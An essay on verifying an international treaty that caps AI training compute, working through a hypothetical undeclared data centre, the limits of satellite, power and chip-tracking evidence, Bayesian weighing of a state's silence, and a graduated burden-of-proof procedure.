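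Both the accuser and the accused have to approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to work with states on lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent delays if they were ready in advance. Otherwise, an accused state could object to every name without formally refusing the inspection. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council changes the number. The limit protects compliant states from harassment, but accusers could use up the quota on weak suspicions.

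Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and can add others later. A majority of two requires both votes, so either country could block an inspection of its own suspected sites unless the accused loses its vote. Together they could order inspections of other countries. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council reflects the actual distribution of power and can change the rules quickly. It is probably also easier for the two governments to accept, since neither is likely to let a group of other states send inspectors into its military facilities.

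The paper also states that the parties must be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction" and supports independent efforts by the United States and China to do so. This standard is subjective, and the dispute over the Ukrainian laboratories shows how an accuser can refuse to be satisfied. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese training run and China blocked the inspection, the agency could keep monitoring the declared data centres, but the United States would have only its own intelligence and whatever China chose to disclose about the suspected site.

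## A suspected AI training run with no inspectors: a worked example

A simplified case shows what governments could conclude without inspecting a suspected site. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires parties to declare any site with more computing power than 16 H100s, as the MIRI draft does, but gives nobody the right to inspect. State A publishes satellite images of an undeclared building in state B that appears to hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and accuses B of a banned run. B denies it and gives no details.

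### A banned run would take little more than a day

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming they run at half their theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers. B's site has 625 times as many chips, so at the same speed per chip it would need 730 days ÷ 625, or about 28 hours.

This assumes that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. In practice, chips in a large cluster lose time exchanging data, but even at a quarter of the assumed efficiency the run would take less than five days. A's estimate of the site's size may also be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps data centres, estimates their capacity partly from their cooling equipment, and TechSpot reports that these estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. The run would take 56 hours with 5,000 H100-equivalents and 14 hours with 20,000.

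The building may stand for years, but the banned run could be finished there in a weekend. In a year of full operation, the site could complete about 310 such runs, complete one run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or only run existing models, which the treaty allows. A's images therefore show what B could do at the site but very little about how B used it.

### What outsiders can find out

Data centres need massive chillers, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives as a key reason researchers can find the large ones. B's site is not large by current standards. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, the biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, over a hundred times as many as B's site.

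*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical limit of satellite detection at roughly the size of B's site. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

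Koopmanschap and Barten rely here on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that size. They acknowledge that one analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

Finding a data centre does not reveal its purpose. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even after a perfect analysis "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". Thermal images can show that a site is operating, but many kinds of site give off heat. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes one that was mining cryptocurrency.

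Electricity records have the same weakness. They could confirm that B's building draws 10 megawatts day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. A would also need spies or help from B's electricity company to get the records, and B could generate its own power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a site's energy use to estimate how much computation it does, but that wouldn't show whether B was training a model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that classifying the work from power use would be difficult if a state were trying to deceive observers.

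Intercepted communications are unlikely to help either. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, but this traffic stays on the site's internal network, which B can disconnect from the outside world.

Customs data could show whether B imported far more chips than its declared sites need. Wasil and colleagues point out that a violator could instead use older or domestically made chips, or buy through shell companies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. B's site would need only about 1 percent of those. Scher and Thiergart still think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and several small sites can train a model together.

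That leaves insiders, who are the most likely source of evidence about the training itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists the people who would know about a secret site, including researchers, the officials who ordered the work, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, accountants and lawyers. Most could confirm only that the site exists. The few researchers who started the run would know its size, but a state can keep that group small and watch it closely.

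Rewards can encourage insiders to speak. Wasil and colleagues report that three whistleblowers received $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. But a reward also gives people a reason to invent a story, just as the hope of asylum gave the yellow rain refugees a reason to tell interviewers what they wanted to hear. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when others can confirm the allegation. This is sensible, but confirmation may be impossible if the run lasted a day and left no trace outside the building.

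B could also have chosen a better hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine a training run with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely build underground or disguise the site as an ordinary industrial building. Their argument about repairs is weaker for a short run, because at Meta's rate B's 10,000 chips would have only five or six interruptions in 28 hours.

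Teague and colleagues also find that satellites have the best chance of detecting an underwater site during construction and maintenance, when ships have to lay cables and move equipment. The Krasnoyarsk radar was similarly visible years before it could have operated. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a presumption that applies only once a site is discovered does not address these.

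### Choosing the basic fact

A presumption is useful only if the accuser can prove the basic fact. If A had to prove the training run first, it would almost never succeed, and if it did, it would no longer need a presumption. A can prove that the site exists, and neutral governments can buy their own satellite images to check. If B has not declared the site, it has already broken the treaty, whatever the chips were used for.

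A refusal to explain the site is just as easy to prove, because the request and any reply can be recorded. The basic fact should therefore be the undeclared site, the refusal, or both, depending on what the treaty presumes from it. The site alone justifies asking B for an explanation, but it is a weak reason to presume training, because the same chips can run existing models. Governments should not presume anything about training unless B has also refused to explain the site.

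### What silence adds to the evidence

How much the refusal should count depends on how often compliant states would also refuse. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 cases like B's, the state has secretly trained a banned model. Evidence like A's turns up for 80 percent of the violators and 10 percent of the compliant states, so such evidence is eight times more likely if there is a violation.

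| Stage | Violators | Compliant states | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Evidence like A's turns up | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| The state stays silent, as 80% of violators and 20% of compliant states do | 32 | 19 | 63% |
| The same, but 60% of compliant states stay silent to protect secrets | 32 | 57 | 36% |

The same calculation can be done with odds. A probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 19, or 30 percent. If silence is four times as likely from a violator, it raises the odds to 32 to 19, or 63 percent. If 60 percent of compliant states also stay silent, compared with 80 percent of violators, silence multiplies the odds by only 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, and the result is 36 percent.

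The second assumption about silence is plausible, since Britain kept its naval orders secret in *Corfu Channel* even though its ships' passage was lawful. But a treaty can make compliant states less likely to stay silent by letting them answer confidentially. Fewer would then have a good reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation. At the lower rate of innocent silence, a state that does give an explanation has only a 10 percent probability of being a violator, even before anyone checks the explanation.

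The result also depends on the starting probability. If that is 1 percent instead of 5, the evidence and the silence (at the 20 percent rate) raise it to only 24 percent, whereas a starting probability of 20 percent rises to 89 percent. A rival of B may start from 20 percent and an ally from 1 percent, so they can disagree even if both calculate correctly.

Governments must also avoid counting the same fact twice. A secret military site would be undeclared and hard for B to discuss, so one innocent cause could explain both A's evidence and B's silence. Satellite images and power records can confirm each other on the site's size, but neither is much evidence of training. Multiplying the odds by 8 for each would exaggerate the case against B.

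### When a probability is high enough to act

Let p be the probability that B has violated the treaty, F the cost of acting against a compliant state (a false accusation), and M the cost of failing to act against a violator (a missed violation). If other states act, they risk an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. If they do nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

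If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent, the preponderance standard that courts use in private suits over money. If a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold is 95 percent.

Different responses have different thresholds because they do different amounts of damage to an innocent state. Suppose that a missed violation costs 10 units (again an invented figure):

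| Response | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Asking B for an explanation | 0.5 | 5% |
| Asking B to accept a neutral visit | 2 | 17% |
| Stopping sales of AI chips to B | 10 | 50% |
| Attacking the site | 190 | 95% |

If the probability of a violation is 30 or 36 percent, other states should ask questions and propose a visit. At 63 percent, they could also stop chip sales. None of these probabilities comes close to justifying an attack.

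The formula assumes that a response prevents all the harm if B is guilty. An attack would probably prevent much less, since B could have copied the finished model elsewhere. If an attack prevented only half the harm, M would fall to 5 and the threshold for attacking would rise to 97 percent.

An accuser who sets M high enough can justify an attack without any evidence. If A considers a missed violation more than 19 times as bad as an attack on an innocent state, its threshold for attacking falls below 5 percent, which was the probability of a violation before anyone had seen the site. This is a real danger in a treaty about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and a government that treated extinction as the result of every missed run could always justify an attack.

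But M should be only the harm that this response to this run would prevent. DeepSeek-R1 already exceeded the limit by a factor of about four, so one more model of that size would be unlikely to lead to superintelligence by itself. The danger grows if B keeps the site running for months or discovers better training methods. F must also include the risk of war between nuclear powers. B's allies can abuse the formula in the opposite direction by setting F so high that no evidence is ever enough. The parties should therefore agree on the standard for each response when they write the treaty, before they know who will accuse whom.

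### A graduated presumption

A treaty could turn these thresholds into a procedure that asks more of B as the evidence against it grows, and more of A as the proposed response becomes more severe:

| Stage | Who must show what | Standard | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A: an undeclared site exists | More likely than not | Request for an explanation |
| Reply | B: some evidence of a lawful use | Burden of production | None if B meets it, apart from the duty to declare the site |
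| No adequate reply | A: B missed the deadline or left the question unanswered | More likely than not | No new AI chips for B |
| B also refuses every confidential way to answer | B: the site's use was lawful | More likely than not | Sanctions that end when B answers |
| Force | A: a banned run took place and force is necessary | Near-certainty, without any presumption | Left to general international law |

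**Trigger.** A should need at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as satellite images and import records, before requesting an explanation from B. This standard applies only to the existence and size of the site. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari based on data about 33 treaties, proposes letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. It argues that states have historically not requested challenge inspections of violators backed by a great power. An automatic trigger could also start the request for an explanation, which would give B less reason to treat the request as hostile. It would also flag many cryptocurrency mines, but that is tolerable if the only consequence is a request for an explanation.

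**Deadline.** No deadline can stop a 28-hour run, which would finish within the 36 hours that the MIRI draft allows just for acknowledging a concern. The treaty should give B enough time to prepare an honest answer, perhaps 30 days. But in 30 days the site could perform about 26 times the permitted computation, so B should have to switch the site off or accept temporary power meters until it has replied. Thermal images could help show whether the site was off. From the day of the request, B should also have to preserve its computer logs, as the International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence.

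Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal as a procedural violation. The procedural route is safer at first because it lets other states respond to B's refusal without inferring what the chips did, and the 36 percent result shows how unreliable that inference can be. The treaty should presume a banned run only if B refuses even the confidential options. B would then bear the burden of proof, as in Morgan's version. The purpose of threatening this presumption would be to get B to produce evidence.

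A should not decide whether B's answer is adequate, because it could keep the case open forever. A panel of technical experts from states allied with neither side could judge the written evidence, even if no state would let it carry out inspections. The parties would have to choose its members before a dispute arose. If the panel accepted B's answer, A could reopen the case only with new evidence.

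The treaty should penalise a state that makes an accusation in bad faith by forging evidence, hiding a test result that contradicts the charge, or repeating a rejected charge without new evidence. Such a state could lose the right to make accusations for a year and pay for the panel's work. Honest mistakes should carry no penalty. In the invented example, 95 of the 135 states that would face a reasonable question are compliant, so penalising every mistaken charge would punish governments for about 70 percent of the questions they ought to ask.

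Drafters could also make hiding a site a breach in itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found seven bans on concealment in their data, all in treaties between two states. Under such a ban, A could also prove a breach by showing from outside that a site had been hidden, such as a data centre under a false factory roof.

### What B could offer

B's easiest defence is to show that the building contains something else. If it is a bitcoin mine, a neutral visitor could confirm this quickly, because bitcoin miners use specialised chips that cannot train AI models.

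If the building does contain AI chips, power records could rule out the run only if the site was new or mostly idle. A 28-hour run at 10 megawatts uses about 280 megawatt-hours. If the site has used less than that since it opened, B could not have completed the run there at the assumed efficiency. A busy site uses that much in little more than a day, so its electricity records would not show whether it was used for training.

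B would then have to show what its chips had been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which a data centre records each job and tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The banned run would use about 4 percent of a month's chip-hours or 0.3 percent of a year's, so B would have to account for more than 96 percent of the month's or 99.7 percent of the year's to rule it out.

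Other states would also need to know that the records are true. One method is to re-run a sample of the jobs and compare the results. Suppose B hides a 28-hour run behind false hourly records, and neutral experts re-run a random tenth of all the records. If re-running always exposes a false record, the chance that the experts miss all 28 is 0.9^28, or about 5 percent. Checking a month of records would take 1,000 H100-equivalents for a month. B would also have to submit a digital fingerprint of every record before learning which ones the experts had chosen. Otherwise, B could correct only the chosen records.

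The experts would need a computer that both A and B trusted not to leak B's data or falsify the result. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, possibly in a neutral country. They think serious work could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable within a few years. Until then, re-running is an option for declared sites that have prepared for it, but probably not for B.

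A neutral visit would still be useful. Visitors could count the chips, copy the power records and look at how the machines connect. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips in small groups joined by slow links can run existing models efficiently but cannot train a large one together. Finding such links at B's site would support its claim that it only runs existing models. But B could have replaced the cables before the visit, so the visitors should compare them with purchase and installation records. They could not tell from the chips alone what B had computed the month before.

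### Military secrets, dual use and proving a negative

The most serious objection is that an innocent B may be unable to answer without exposing its armed forces. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Information that proves compliance can also help an enemy, and a military that depends on AI chips may not want anyone to know where the chips are. Harack and colleagues point out that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use the inspectors' findings to attack his regime.

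A has already published the building's location. Harack and colleagues observe that the tradeoff disappears when foreign intelligence has already revealed everything that verification would expose. B can no longer justify its silence by the need to hide the building, but it may still need to hide the data and programs inside. Confidential options should cover only those, for example by letting visitors see the power meters and the network but not the screens. If B refuses even this, the 20 percent assumption about innocent silence becomes more realistic than the 60 percent one.

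Dual use is a less serious problem for this treaty than it seems, because the treaty limits the size of a training run whatever its purpose. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the nerve agent sarin, which they say has no civilian use, with a group of AI chips, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Under this treaty, A does not have to prove what the model was for.

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, doubts that states could verify a halt in AI development at all. "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," he writes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026). He is right that a treaty cannot depend on examining models, which B could copy and hide. Chips and sites are physical, so limits on them are easier to check. But Harack and colleagues conclude that intelligence gathering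 alone cannot reliably verify rules on AI, so the presumption would be a poor substitute for inspectors.

B may also object that it cannot prove a negative, a problem that Harack and colleagues call an "asymmetric burden of proof". They describe three ways verifiers deal with it, all of which could make B's task easier. Verifiers concentrate on declared sites and activities, so B should have to explain only one building without proving that it has no others. They look for gaps and contradictions in the declarations, which A would do using its satellites and customs analysts. They also make use of the limited supply of chips. The more of its chips B can account for, the smaller any secret project can be.

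These methods depend on records that B must start keeping before anyone accuses it. B could not recreate logs that its computers never saved, just as Iraq could not recreate its missing records years later. The treaty should specify from the start which power data, job records and chip registers every large site must keep, and for how long. If B's site opened before the treaty took effect, missing logs from before that date should not count against it. Chip accounting would also miss any chips that B had made secretly. Harack and colleagues think that heavy investment in known factories leaves a country less money and fewer skilled people for hidden ones, but this gives only a rough limit on how many chips could be missing from the accounts.
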